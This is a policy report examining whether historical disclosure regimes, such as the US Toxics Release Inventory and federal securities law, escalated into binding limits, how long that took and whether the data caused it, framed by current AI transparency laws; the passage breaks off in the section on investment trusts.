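# Whether historical disclosure regimes led to binding regulation, and how quickly

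## What counts as disclosure becoming binding regulation

A disclosure regime imposes a legal duty to collect, report or publish information about an activity but does not itself limit that activity. Such duties cover company accounts, the ingredients in packaged food and factories' yearly toxic releases. The US Congress required ingredient labels on food in 1906, after journalists had described filthy meatpacking plants, but disclosure regimes stayed rare for most of the twentieth century. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) dates their rise in the United States to the mid-1980s, after lawmakers had favored first rules and penalties, then taxes, subsidies and trading systems.

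Some disclosure regimes stand alone for decades. In other cases, lawmakers later add a binding limit, which is an enforceable rule on conduct or outcomes, such as an emission cap, a product ban or a licence requirement. Escalation is the adoption of a binding limit on an activity that was previously subject only to disclosure. What one counts as escalation affects the answers a good deal when asking how often it happens, how many years it takes and whether the reported information contributed to it.

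Several of the first AI laws, including California's, set transparency requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is too early to assess in detail how they affect risk. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes transparency as a weak instrument but a necessary precondition for stronger ones. This is reassuring only if the stronger ones arrive in time, and there may not be much time if transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes the economy and society, is likely within a few years.

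### Disclosure, verification and limits

A law that makes a soup manufacturer print the grams of salt on the label is a disclosure rule. A law that makes the manufacturer submit that figure to an auditor or inspector for checking is a verification rule. A law that bans the sale of soup above a certain salt content is a binding limit. Under the first two laws, the manufacturer can sell soup with any amount of salt, as long as the label is accurate.

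Fung and colleagues distinguish standards from disclosure rules by the signals they give companies. A standard specifies whether and when a company must change its practices, and sometimes how and by how much. A disclosure rule specifies none of this and relies on customers, investors or neighbours to react to the information, and on the company to respond to them.

A rule requiring disclosures to be verified is stricter than disclosure alone, but it does not count as escalation to binding regulation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what the law requires companies to disclose and any mechanism that makes the disclosures accurate. The paper is about AI training data, but it illustrates the gap with American nutrition labels. An inspector can narrow the gap by checking that a soup's label lists its salt content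 correctly, but the check does not require the manufacturer to use less salt. An audit is also only as demanding as the standard behind it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that existing AI rules contain few substantive standards and generally require only that companies have some safety policy. An auditor applying such rules can hold a company to its own promises but to little else.

Real rules often mix the types. The grading system that Los Angeles County adopted in 1997 combines disclosure with verification. An inspector scores each restaurant on a 100-point checklist, deducting points for problems such as rodent droppings or re-served food, and the restaurant must display the resulting A, B or C in its window. The grade card itself does not require restaurants to clean their kitchens, but kitchens still got cleaner. Fung and colleagues cite early research that found higher revenue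 at restaurants with high grades, lower revenue at those with a C, and a significant drop in hospital admissions for food-related illness.

A disclosure regime can succeed or fail without ever escalating to binding limits, so a count of escalations measures only whether limits followed, not whether disclosure worked. The same paper describes American state systems for reporting medical errors, which proved ineffective partly because errors are hard to detect and partly because most patients pay no attention to hospital report cards.

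Compulsory product warnings count as disclosure here because the product stays on sale. Fung and colleagues exclude warnings such as "keep out of the reach of children" from their definition of transparency, since a warning gives the public an expert's conclusion instead of the facts. Reports that go only to a regulator also count, although Fung and colleagues require publication. They note that officials traditionally gathered information to write or enforce standards, and that most of it stayed in government files. If a standard was already in force when the reporting began, the case does not count as escalation. A tax is not a binding limit, because it changes the price of an activity but still permits it.

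A bigger disclosure duty does not count as binding regulation either, though the two are easy to confuse because the politics can look identical. A focusing event, which is a disaster or scandal that brings sudden political attention to a risk, often leads to more disclosure rather than limits. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in an earlier paper also called *The Political Economy of Transparency*, give the example of sport utility vehicles. In 2000 investigators found that tyre failures combined with top-heavy design had caused rollovers that killed hundreds of motorists, and Congress responded by requiring public disclosure of each model's rollover risk. Under the definition above, that is a new disclosure regime, not an escalation.

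A state or province can also impose limits, unless a higher government has preempted them. A law preempts lower governments when it removes their power to set their own rules on the same matter. The wording of such a law can decide how much power states keep, as with the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed rewriting the clause as a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive.

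### Four dates and two intervals

Four dates describe each case. An invented one will show how they work. Suppose a country is worried about the solvents that dry cleaners use:

| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| Parliament adopts a duty to report solvent emissions | 2000 |
| The first figures come out | 2003 |
| Parliament adopts a cap on those emissions | 2009 |
| Inspectors can first enforce the cap | 2012 |

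The enactment interval, from adoption of the disclosure duty to adoption of the binding limit, is nine years. It measures how long the politics took. The effective interval, from adoption of the duty to the date the first binding limit could be enforced, is twelve years. This interval matters more to people exposed to the hazard, such as someone who lives above a dry cleaner. It can be much longer than the enactment interval when a legislature orders a limit in principle and leaves an agency to set the numbers, or when it gives companies years to comply.

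This report counts from 2000, although nobody saw any data until 2003, because a legislator voting for a disclosure law today wants to know the whole wait for binding regulation, including the delay before the first report. Counting from publication would give six years, and would be better for someone who wanted to know how fast a legislature learns from figures. No starting point is neutral. Event history modeling is the standard name for the statistics of how long things last before they change, and *Event History Modeling*, by Box-Steffensmeier and Jones, treats the choice of starting point as a matter of theory, not statistics.

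Box-Steffensmeier and Jones also separate calendar time from clock time. A duty from the 1930s and one from the 1980s begin in different calendar years, but each starts at year zero on its own clock, so the two can be compared. The decades still differ, and a nine-year interval under one kind of legislature may not predict the interval under another.

The date of first publication is evidence about causes, and it is often more decisive than the other three dates. It is not used to calculate either interval.

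### Did the data bring about the limit?

A disclosure duty's influence on a later limit falls into one of three grades. In the strongest, the disclosed data prompted the limit, and without it lawmakers would have adopted none, or adopted one much later. In the second, lawmakers would have adopted a limit anyway, but the data affected what it covered or how strict it was. In the weakest, the limit merely came after the disclosure duty.

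The tests for these grades come from process tracing, a method of judging causes within a single case by looking for diagnostic evidence. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies these tests by what passing or failing them would show. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates a hypothesis, while passing one only keeps it under consideration. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms a hypothesis, and failing one weakens it somewhat. A "straw-in-the-wind" test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and eliminate its rivals, but Collier concedes that this is often hard to achieve in social science.

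In the dry cleaner example, the 2003 figures could have prompted the cap only if they came out before the push for a cap began. This is a hoop test, and the explanation would fail it if a bill from 2002 contained the same cap. The smoking gun, if there is one, will usually be in the legislative record. It might be a committee report that gives the figures as its reason to act, or a statement by an opponent who changed sides because of them. Merely citing the figures is weaker evidence, because politicians quote convenient numbers to support things they already wanted. Collier allows that the same piece of evidence may be a smoking gun in one case and a straw in the wind in another, depending on what the researcher already knows.

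Showing that the data shaped a limit that was coming anyway requires two findings. The first is evidence of a campaign that predates the data, such as earlier bills, lawsuits or an agency's draft standard. The second is a feature of the limit that reflects the data, such as a cap that covers exactly the solvents on the reporting list or a threshold that matches what the cleanest shops had reported. A case with only the first finding drops to the weakest grade.

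The weakest grade, "merely came later", covers two different situations. Sometimes there is positive evidence that something else led to the regulation, as when a solvent fire kills a family in 2008, the cap passes a few months later, and nobody in the debate mentions the reports. More often, the record doesn't show whether the data played a role. That absence is a failed smoking-gun test, which makes it less likely that the data mattered but doesn't rule it out, since an official may have used the figures to draft the cap and left no trace. "Merely came later" therefore has to mean only that nobody has shown an influence.

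The fire and the figures could also both have contributed to the cap. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier discusses Sherry Zaks's argument that competing explanations are not always mutually exclusive. The fire could explain why parliament acted in 2009 rather than 2015, while the figures explain which solvents the cap covers. That case belongs in the middle grade, and many real cases probably resemble it.

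### Famous cases and missing ones

People mostly remember the disclosure regimes that were followed by binding regulation, so estimates based on those regimes will overstate how often regulation follows disclosure.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly studying only cases where the outcome occurred can mislead. Scholars of economic development had studied a few fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all of them tightly controlled organised labour, and concluded that such control helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the slope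 was slightly negative.

Her second comparison is the more useful warning. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation. Choosing countries from that region was nearly the same as choosing them for their growth, because the region grew unusually fast. Drawing every disclosure case from one country in one busy period of law-making would run the same risk, even if no case was chosen for its outcome.

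Research in other fields also tends to leave out failures. Levick (2013) finds that research on electoral reform has largely omitted unsuccessful reforms, and argues that explaining when reform happens requires looking at cases where it doesn't. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, repeat an older complaint that most research on how laws spread between American states samples laws that many states adopted. The remedy is to count the disclosure regimes that nobody writes about. There may be many, since Fung and colleagues note that federal and state legislators in the United States alone had created scores of transparency systems by 2004. Which regimes belong in the count is open to dispute. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, treats choosing the right frame of comparison as crucial to any charge of bias,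 and it is unclear whether school report cards were ever candidates for escalation to binding regulation in the way that pollution registers were.

Counting regimes that have not escalated raises a second difficulty, because they still might. Such a case is censored, meaning that its interval is known only to exceed the time between adoption and the date of counting. Leaving censored cases out makes escalation look likelier and faster than it is. Suppose that four of ten regimes escalated, after 4, 6, 9 and 13 years, and the other six have run for between 10 and 40 years with no limit. The four took eight years on average, but "it takes about eight years" would be badly misleading as a description of all ten, because only three had a limit ten years after adoption.

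The opposite mistake is to record censored cases as failures. Mallinson and Jansa recall a well-known 1990 study of state lotteries that followed adoptions up to 1986, when 27 states had one. By 2013, 44 did. Recording the other 23 states as never adopting would therefore have been wrong for 17 of them. The remaining six still had no lottery in 2013, so it would also have been unsafe to assume that every state would eventually adopt one. Statistical methods known as cure models avoid that assumption and estimate the chance that some cases never will.

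A censored case is stronger evidence the older it is. Forty years of reporting without a limit is real evidence that disclosure can stall, but a single year without one is evidence of almost nothing. Mallinson and Jansa mention early studies that rest on only 8 to 12 adoptions, and warn that the results can change drastically when a few more are added. Few historical disclosure regimes have well-documented dates, so one or two more cases could also shift any average interval by years.

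## The US Toxics Release Inventory and the 1990 limits on toxic air pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories release into the air, water and ground each year. Congress created it in 1986 and four years later, in November 1990, ordered limits on 189 toxic air pollutants. Politicians quoted the register's figures in arguing for the 1990 law, but the push for limits had begun before the figures came out. Most of the limits came long after the law passed.

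### From Bhopal to the first figures

In 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas, killing thousands of people. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces the law behind the inventory to this disaster and its aftermath. GAO reported that Americans learned a month after Bhopal that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Another leak there in 1985 sent dozens of people to hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, one section of which set up the inventory.

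*EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* (Peach, 1991), a senior GAO official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, sets out the reporting rules. Manufacturers with ten or more full-time employees had to report if they produced, imported or processed over 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or used over 10,000 pounds of one. Congress took the list of more than 300 chemicals from lists that New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own right-to-know programmes. For each chemical, the factory had to estimate how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how many it shipped elsewhere for treatment or disposal. It sent these reports every year to the state and to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to make them public.

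A furniture factory that used 12,000 pounds of a listed solvent therefore had to file a report, but the right-to-know law did not stop it from letting all 12,000 pounds evaporate. Unlike the rules on drinking-water monitoring, the law did not require anyone to make a later decision about limits, though it did list developing regulations and standards as one purpose of the data.

The first reports covered 1987 and were due in July 1988. In April 1989 EPA (1989) announced the national totals, drawn from 75,000 reports by 17,500 facilities. Factories had released 2.7 billion pounds of listed chemicals into the air. They had released 9.7 billion pounds into water, but 95 percent of that was sodium sulfate, which the agency had already proposed to drop from the list because it did no significant harm. William Reilly, the head of EPA, warned that the totals did not measure how much of a chemical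 anyone had breathed or drunk, but he also said, "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act."

Campaigners had obtained the numbers before the official announcement. In a report for the National Wildlife Federation dated 22 March, Dean and Burke (1989) used a month-old EPA computer summary and called federal regulation of toxic air pollutants a total failure. On the same day, Mickey Leland, a congressman from Texas, held a press conference on an early total for air emissions, 2.4 billion pounds. Leland (1989) criticised EPA for underestimating the problem and promised to co-sponsor a bill requiring factories to use the best available technology to limit emissions.

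### How the 1990 law worked

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave EPA broad authority to set strict emission standards for hazardous air pollutants (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992), but by 1990 the agency had set them for only seven substances.

One explanation is that the old law required too much. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, notes that EPA had to base its standards on health alone, without considering cost. Many toxic chemicals may do harm even in small amounts, so a health-based standard would in practice have meant zero emissions, at enormous expense. EPA avoided this by setting almost no standards.

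The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act removed the choice. According to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, Congress itself listed 189 pollutants and gave EPA a year to list the kinds of facility that emitted them. These included "major sources", which emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination, and smaller "area sources" such as dry cleaners. For each kind of facility, EPA had to write a standard based on "maximum achievable control technology", the law's term for the best methods already in use in that industry. If the cleanest plants captured 95 percent of their solvent vapour, for example, EPA could require the others to capture nearly as much without first deciding how much vapour was safe.

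In a second stage, eight years after a technology standard took effect, EPA had to consider health again by examining the remaining risk and deciding whether to tighten the controls. For the first stage, EPA had two years to set standards for forty kinds of facility and ten years to set them for all kinds. Companies that voluntarily cut emissions early could get six extra years to comply.

The case counts as escalation, though not for every pollutant. Seven substances fall outside the definition because their limits came before the reporting duty. Other chemicals were already partly controlled for different reasons. Reilly said in 1989 that rules against smog and soot had cut toxic air emissions by 40 percent over the previous decade. But for the great majority of the 189 pollutants, the 1990 law required the first federal air standards that treated them as toxic.

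### A ten-year schedule that took thirteen

The 1990 law ordered limits, but they did not bind a factory until EPA wrote the standard for its industry, so the effective interval is longer than four years. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* reports that the first second-stage standards, for coke ovens (which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking), were due in 2001. Second-stage standards come eight years after the technology standard, so the technology standard for coke ovens probably dates from 1993. The best available estimate of the effective interval is therefore about seven years, or somewhat more if the ovens were given time to comply.

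Most industries waited much longer. According to GAO's *EPA's Efforts to Issue Air Toxic Standards* (1995), EPA had issued 26 of the first 45 technology standards by September 1995, nearly three years after the deadline for the first 40. EPA told GAO it would meet the 1997 and 2000 deadlines for the other 129. It finished in February 2004, four years late, with 96 rules covering 174 types of industrial facility.

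| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Congress adopts the reporting duty | 1986 |
| EPA announces the first national totals | April 1989 |
| Congress orders limits on 189 air pollutants | November 1990 |
| First technology standard | about 1993 (inferred) |
| EPA completes the technology standards | February 2004 |

Someone living near a plant in the last group waited more than 17 years from the reporting law to a standard.

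The rest of the programme ran even later. Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006) reports GAO's finding that the 1990 law had set EPA 453 tasks on air toxics, of which 303 were due by 2006. EPA had completed 12 of those on time and 202 late, and had not completed the other 89. Earthjustice, an environmental law group and not a neutral source, added in *Government Report Finds EPA Fails In Protecting Against Toxic Air Pollution* that more than three quarters of the standards for toxic pollution in cities were still missing almost six years after their deadline.

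The limits came late despite precise statutory deadlines. The deadlines may still have made a difference, because the agency had issued only seven standards in twenty years without them.

### Did the figures bring about the limits?

There is evidence that the inventory influenced the 1990 law. EPA's summary of the law cites the inventory's figure of 2.7 billion pounds to show that toxic air pollution was widespread. Peach told the senators in 1991 that sponsors of the law had used the air data "to successfully show the need to regulate more air pollutants". GAO's abstract of his testimony, *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* (1991), says that agencies and private groups used the data "extensively" to enact laws. This is slightly stronger than Peach's own statement, which called the use of the data extensive and gave the enactment of laws as one example.

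However, GAO was reviewing how well the inventory worked, not why Congress had passed the Clean Air Act amendments. It was therefore likely to hear from people who had found the inventory useful.

The claim that the data prompted the limits fails the hoop test, because the campaign for limits came first. In December 1984, Henry Waxman, a California congressman, charged that Union Carbide and other companies were routinely venting large quantities of toxic gas in West Virginia. The following March, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, had told House subcommittees that he would support federal legislation to regulate hazardous air pollutants, and that he also supported more public disclosure. EPA had no national totals to announce until four years later. The Bhopal disaster created demand for disclosure and limits at the same time, and Congress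 required disclosure first.

Reilly's remark about needing a new Clean Air Act is weak evidence that the inventory prompted new legislation, because he worked for a president who had already promised to act on clean air. George H. W. Bush's clean-air plan followed two months later, and the White House (1989) presented it as the fulfilment of a major campaign commitment. Bush had won the election in November 1988, five months before the inventory's totals were announced. His plan also dealt with acid rain and urban smog, and it was the first proposal by any administration for a sweeping revision of the Act since 1977. Given his promise and the presence of those two problems on the agenda, a clean-air bill was likely even without the inventory.

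The data could still have shaped what the bill did about toxic chemicals. Before 1989 many people thought of toxic air mainly as a hazard for workers inside the plants, whom workplace rules already covered. A national total in the billions of pounds made that view hard to hold. Peach's statement that sponsors used the data to argue for regulating more pollutants is consistent with this account, as is the increase from seven substances to 189.

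Other features of the law had little to do with the inventory. Coke ovens were among the first industries to get a standard, yet Peach listed their emissions among the known or possible carcinogens that the inventory left out. Congress turned to technology standards because the old health-based approach had failed, which was clear before the inventory had collected any data. The estimates of deaths also came from other sources, and they were shaky. EPA's summary puts annual cancer deaths at 1,000 to 3,000 in one paragraph and at 300 to 1,500 in the next.

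The inventory did suit the kind of law that Congress chose, which was based on technology standards. The argument for such standards requires only a belief that factories are emitting a great deal and that the worst of them could do as well as the best, and figures for pounds of emissions were good enough to support it. Those figures would have been a poor basis for a health standard because they don't show the dose people receive.

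On balance, this case belongs in the middle grade because the data probably widened the limits on air toxics in a law that was coming anyway. The four-year interval therefore reflects the timetable of the Clean Air Act as a whole more than the speed at which Congress learned from the reports. The 19-month gap between the national totals and the law is a better guide to how quickly lawmakers can use new figures, but only when they already have a bill under way.

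### What the states did with the figures

Louisiana offers better evidence that the data prompted a limit. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, report that the state ranked third in the country for toxic emissions in the first inventory. The legislature passed an air-toxics law that same year, 1989, partly because of the ranking and the resulting criticism. The law aimed to halve emissions by 1994, using tools that included emission standards and requirements for control equipment. It passed three years after Congress enacted the federal reporting duty and less than a year after the data were published. However, Fung and O'Rourke rely on a single account from 1989 for the link between the ranking and the law, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

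Peach named Massachusetts and Oregon as states that had used the inventory to pass stricter laws, but these laws were weaker than that description suggests. Oregon required companies that filed reports to set goals for reducing their pollution, and a company could comply by writing down a goal of its own. Massachusetts set a statewide goal of halving its toxic waste by 1997. Neither provision capped what a given factory could release.

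The same is true of most laws of this type. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1992) identified ten states with laws that clearly promoted using fewer toxic chemicals, and found that these laws relied mainly on company plans, technical help for small firms, and progress reports. Eight of the states funded their programmes with fees or fines on companies. Neither a duty to plan nor a fee is a binding limit. Several states did set binding limits on lead, cadmium and mercury in packaging, and banned products whose packaging exceeded them. The inventory is an unlikely cause of those limits because it covers releases from factories, not metals in packaging.

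Attempts to extend disclosure to chemical use then stalled. Critics of the inventory had noticed that a factory could report lower releases by changing its accounting or cutting production, and they wanted companies to report how much of each chemical they used as well as how much escaped. Massachusetts and New Jersey already required this. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1997) identified 12 similar bills in six other states between January 1991 and February 1997: four in Michigan, three in Florida, two in California, and one each in Colorado, Hawaii and Maryland. None became law with the reporting requirement intact. Seven never got past the first committee stage, and one passed without the requirement. Opponents argued that reports on chemical use would expose trade secrets and cost too much, and Minnesota's waste office concluded after a study that the burden on industry would outweigh the benefits.

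Accounts of the inventory's success rarely discuss these bills. Their failure counts against the idea that one popular disclosure law makes the next step easy, since six legislatures declined to require more disclosure even after seeing several years of federal data. It is not direct evidence about the rate at which disclosure leads to binding limits, because the bills would not have added any limits.

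### Disclosure as a substitute for limits

Reported releases fell after 1988. If publicity alone led factories to cut their releases, lawmakers had less need to set limits, and a disclosure regime could hold back binding regulation instead of leading to it.

Fung and O'Rourke make the strongest claim that publicity reduced pollution. Releases and waste transfers of the listed chemicals fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, while industrial emissions of the ordinary pollutants covered by the Clean Air Act hardly fell and in some cases rose. They attribute the drop to a kind of blacklisting. Journalists and campaigners used the inventory to name the worst polluter in a city or state, and more than 800 newspaper and magazine articles did so. When the company at the top of the list cut its releases to get off it, the next one took its place. Other companies responded before they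 could be named. Shortly before the first figures came out, the chemical company Monsanto pledged to cut its releases by 90 percent in three years.

Some of the reductions came only from changes in how companies reported their releases. Fung and O'Rourke concede that companies could remove releases from their reports by reclassifying on-site recycling as part of the production process. The data were also incomplete and rarely checked. Peach testified that at least 10,000 of the 30,000 facilities required to report had not done so, and that EPA's regional offices had reviewed data quality at only 27 of the 19,000 or more that had.

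Bui tested the publicity explanation on oil refineries, which cannot easily swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one because nearly all of their input is crude oil. Bui linked each refinery's reported releases from 1987 to 1995 with confidential census data on what it bought, made and spent on pollution control. Releases fell over the period even though refineries produced more and shifted towards products that normally bring higher toxic releases.

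Investors do not seem to have been the cause. Earlier studies had found that the share prices of heavy polluters dropped on the day the data came out. Bui objected that the data come out on the same day for every company, so a drop across the whole industry can be mistaken for a reaction to the pollution data. When Bui treated the reporting oil companies as a single portfolio, their returns were unusual on 4 of the 50 trading days around the announcements, compared with the two or three expected by chance. On two of those four days, the returns were unusually high.

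State governments seem to have mattered more. Bui compared states that had added nothing to the federal inventory, states that had added reporting duties or help for companies, and states that had set a numerical target for cutting toxic releases. Extra reporting and help had no detectable effect. After a state adopted a target, its refineries released 10 to 14 fewer pounds a year per barrel of daily capacity than refineries elsewhere, a very large effect given that the sample average was about 9 pounds. Bui adjusted for starting levels, but refineries in the target states had started out much dirtier and so had more room to improve, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the estimate.

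Conventional regulation also had an effect. Counties that miss the national standards for ordinary pollutants such as sulphur dioxide must impose stricter controls, and refineries in those counties had lower toxic releases, by 2.6 pounds on the same measure. The equipment refineries installed to control ordinary pollutants apparently also reduced toxic emissions. Bui concluded that the inventory's effect had been overstated, and that it most probably worked by giving state and local governments a basis for stricter regulation.

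This supports the view that disclosure gets results through government action, at least in one industry. It is weaker evidence for escalation as defined here, because a statewide target need not be enforceable against an individual refinery. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a recent law review article, reaches a similar judgement about a wider set of environmental disclosure rules. It finds that they often fail to change behaviour, and that the promising ones work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or markets.

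There is also evidence that disclosure can reduce the enforcement of existing limits. *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities* (Li, 2019) compares otherwise similar facilities on either side of the inventory's size thresholds for reporting, and also uses the inventory's extension to new industries in 1998. Regulators carried out significantly fewer activities under the Clean Air Act at facilities that disclosed, but did not seem to react when a facility's figures rose or fell from year to year. Li's favourable interpretation is that the data give regulators useful information and that pressure from other users of the data replaces some of the regulators' work. A less favourable interpretation is that a factory earns some leniency merely by filing. Because the study covers only the enforcement of existing rules, it cannot show that disclosure delays new ones, but it does show officials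 treating disclosure and regulatory activity as partial substitutes.

### Wider reporting and an attempt to narrow it

The inventory grew after 1990. According to later notes on the recommendations in GAO's *Toxic Chemicals* (1991), in 1993 President Clinton ordered federal facilities to report, and EPA added about 300 chemicals in 1994 and later proposed to include more industries. GAO had also asked Congress to give EPA explicit authority to inspect facilities, which would have strengthened verification of their reports, but nobody had introduced a bill as of the note on that recommendation.

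In December 2006 EPA loosened the reporting requirements, under pressure from the White House budget office to reduce paperwork. A facility normally files a detailed form for each chemical, listing the pounds released to air, water and land. A shorter form certifies only that the facility is below a threshold, without giving quantities. EPA raised that threshold from 500 to 2,000 pounds of releases for most chemicals. EPA estimated that the change would affect less than 1 percent of the pounds reported nationally. GAO calculated that it would let more than 3,500 facilities stop giving details and could remove over 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports. Both estimates can be right because the affected facilities each release little, though such a facility may still be the main source of toxic chemicals in its town. EPA estimated that industry would save about $6 million a year, which GAO thought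 was too high. GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the change.

The inventory is still expanding in 2026. In February EPA added PFHxS-Na, another of the PFAS, a large family of chemicals that persist in the environment and the human body. According to National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* (2026), companies must report it once they pass 100 pounds, with the first reports due in July 2027. EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026) counts 206 PFAS on the list. EPA added the compound because a defence law passed by Congress for 2020 requires the agency to add new PFAS every year.

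Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reported in August that EPA's separate estimates of cancer risk from air pollution were missing this year, after communities had used them for decades to hold polluters to account. Those estimates address the gap Reilly pointed out in 1989 between the pounds a factory releases and the danger to people living nearby.

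## Financial disclosure and the limits that followed in US law

Federal securities law began in 1933 as a disclosure regime, and for ordinary companies it is still mainly that. Congress later set limits in some areas of finance, between two and 68 years after a reporting duty. Information contributed most to those limits when the government had collected it through an inquiry, and least when companies had reported it to investors.

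### The choice made in 1933 and 1934

By 1932, stocks on the New York Stock Exchange had lost 83 percent of their value, according to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007). Congressional hearings revealed inflated earnings, insider trading and secret deals at leading banks.

Many states already had a stricter remedy than disclosure. Their "blue sky" laws, which governed the sale of securities, let officials block an issue or allow it only on conditions. An official who thought a gold mine was a bad investment could keep its shares out of the state, even if the promoter had described the mine frankly. But as Douglas (1934) pointed out in *Protecting the Investor*, each state's power ended at its border, while the securities business operated across state lines. In 1922 Congressman Denison of Illinois had proposed a federal ban on using the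 mails to sell securities in breach of state law, which would have helped states enforce their refusals, but Congress did not pass it.

The Securities Act of 1933 gave federal officials no such power to refuse. A company selling securities across state lines had to register facts about itself and the securities with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and give buyers a shorter version called a prospectus. Buyers could sue the company, its directors, its underwriters and its accountants over false statements or important omissions. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 regulated the stock exchanges. Together, the two acts required publicly traded companies to file annual and quarterly reports, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee both acts. Under these disclosure rules, the owner of a gold mine with little chance of profit could still sell shares in it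 to anyone if the prospectus described the mine honestly.

James Landis, an FTC member who had played a major part in drafting the 1933 act, defended it in a published debate. In *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, he wrote that the federal law drew on much of the states' experience, but it did not include their power to refuse unsound securities.

Felix Frankfurter, President Roosevelt's senior adviser on the legislation, called the 1933 act "a modest first installment" in protecting the public. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, he and William O. Douglas, a Yale law professor who later chaired the SEC, argued that the act was too weak, while the securities industry called it an overreach. Frankfurter's phrase implies that he expected more to follow, but it doesn't specify whether that meant more disclosure or binding limits.

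Douglas thought disclosure would fail the investors who needed protection, because they could not understand a balance sheet or would ignore it in the hope of a quick profit. The act was also hardest on large, established businesses, whose affairs were difficult to describe. A new holding company or investment trust was easy to register because it was simple to describe, yet these were among the schemes that had done the most harm in the 1920s. Congress set limits on utility holding companies the following year and on investment trusts in 1940.

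### Utilities and investment trusts

Three sets of reporting duties and later limits bear on whether financial disclosure leads to binding regulation. The first set has two stages.

| Reporting duty | Year | Later limit | Year | Enactment interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry into utilities | 1928 | Public Utility Holding Company Act | 1935 | 7 years |
| SEC study of investment companies | 1935 | Investment Company Act | 1940 | 5 years |
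| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | 1975 | Community Reinvestment Act | 1977 | 2 years |
| Periodic reports by listed companies | 1934 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 2002 | 68 years |

In 1928 the Senate ordered the FTC to investigate the holding companies that controlled much of the country's gas and electricity supply. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and the utility groups had stacked holding companies in pyramids, so that a small investment at the top could control many local power companies. The inquiry only loosely fits the definition of a disclosure regime, because it temporarily required an agency to collect and publish facts rather than requiring companies to report them on an ongoing basis.

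Congress based its findings in the first section of the *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* on facts "disclosed by the reports of the Federal Trade Commission", on reports by a House committee, and on facts "otherwise disclosed". The abuses it listed included fictitious asset values, excessive charges to local power companies for services and materials, and control through disproportionately small investments.

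The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 allowed the SEC to confine a holding company to a single region. Karst, in *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*, describes a "death sentence" clause that authorised the dissolution of any company that failed to show within five years that it served an efficient local function. On that account, the interval before the clause took effect could have been as long as twelve years, although other parts of the act applied sooner. Companies resisted, and the SEC had to sue to enforce even the duty to register, as Chief Justice Hughes recounts in *Electric Bond Share Co v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. In 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regional limit and ruled that it could apply even to a holding company that had committed none of the listed abuses.

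The act's reference to the FTC reports is strong but not conclusive evidence that the inquiry mattered. Congress had a legal reason to recite such findings, since it needed to show that the holding companies affected interstate commerce. Some kind of bill was also likely without the inquiry, because the act was an important part of Roosevelt's legislative programme and the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire in 1932 had drawn attention to the problem. The inquiry probably explains the act's detail, because a bankruptcy does not by itself reveal what a holding company charged its subsidiaries for materials. The 1935 act therefore belongs in the middle grade.

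Section 30 of the same act began the second stage by ordering the SEC to study investment trusts and investment companies, which pool the public's savings and invest them in securities. This study had a stronger effect on the law that followed.

Healy (1940), in *Statement of Commissioner Robert E. Healy*, reported the SEC's findings to senators. Promoters had created about 1,300 of these companies in fifteen years, and only half still existed. Investors had lost about $3 billion of the $7 billion they had put in. Even sophisticated people had misunderstood what they were buying. The research director of General Motors testified that in 1930 he had paid $260,000 for shares he took to be much like life insurance, and had got back $20,000. Healy also described two men who testified about stripping the assets of some trusts and, he said, almost literally took time off from the hearing to arrange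 the looting of others.

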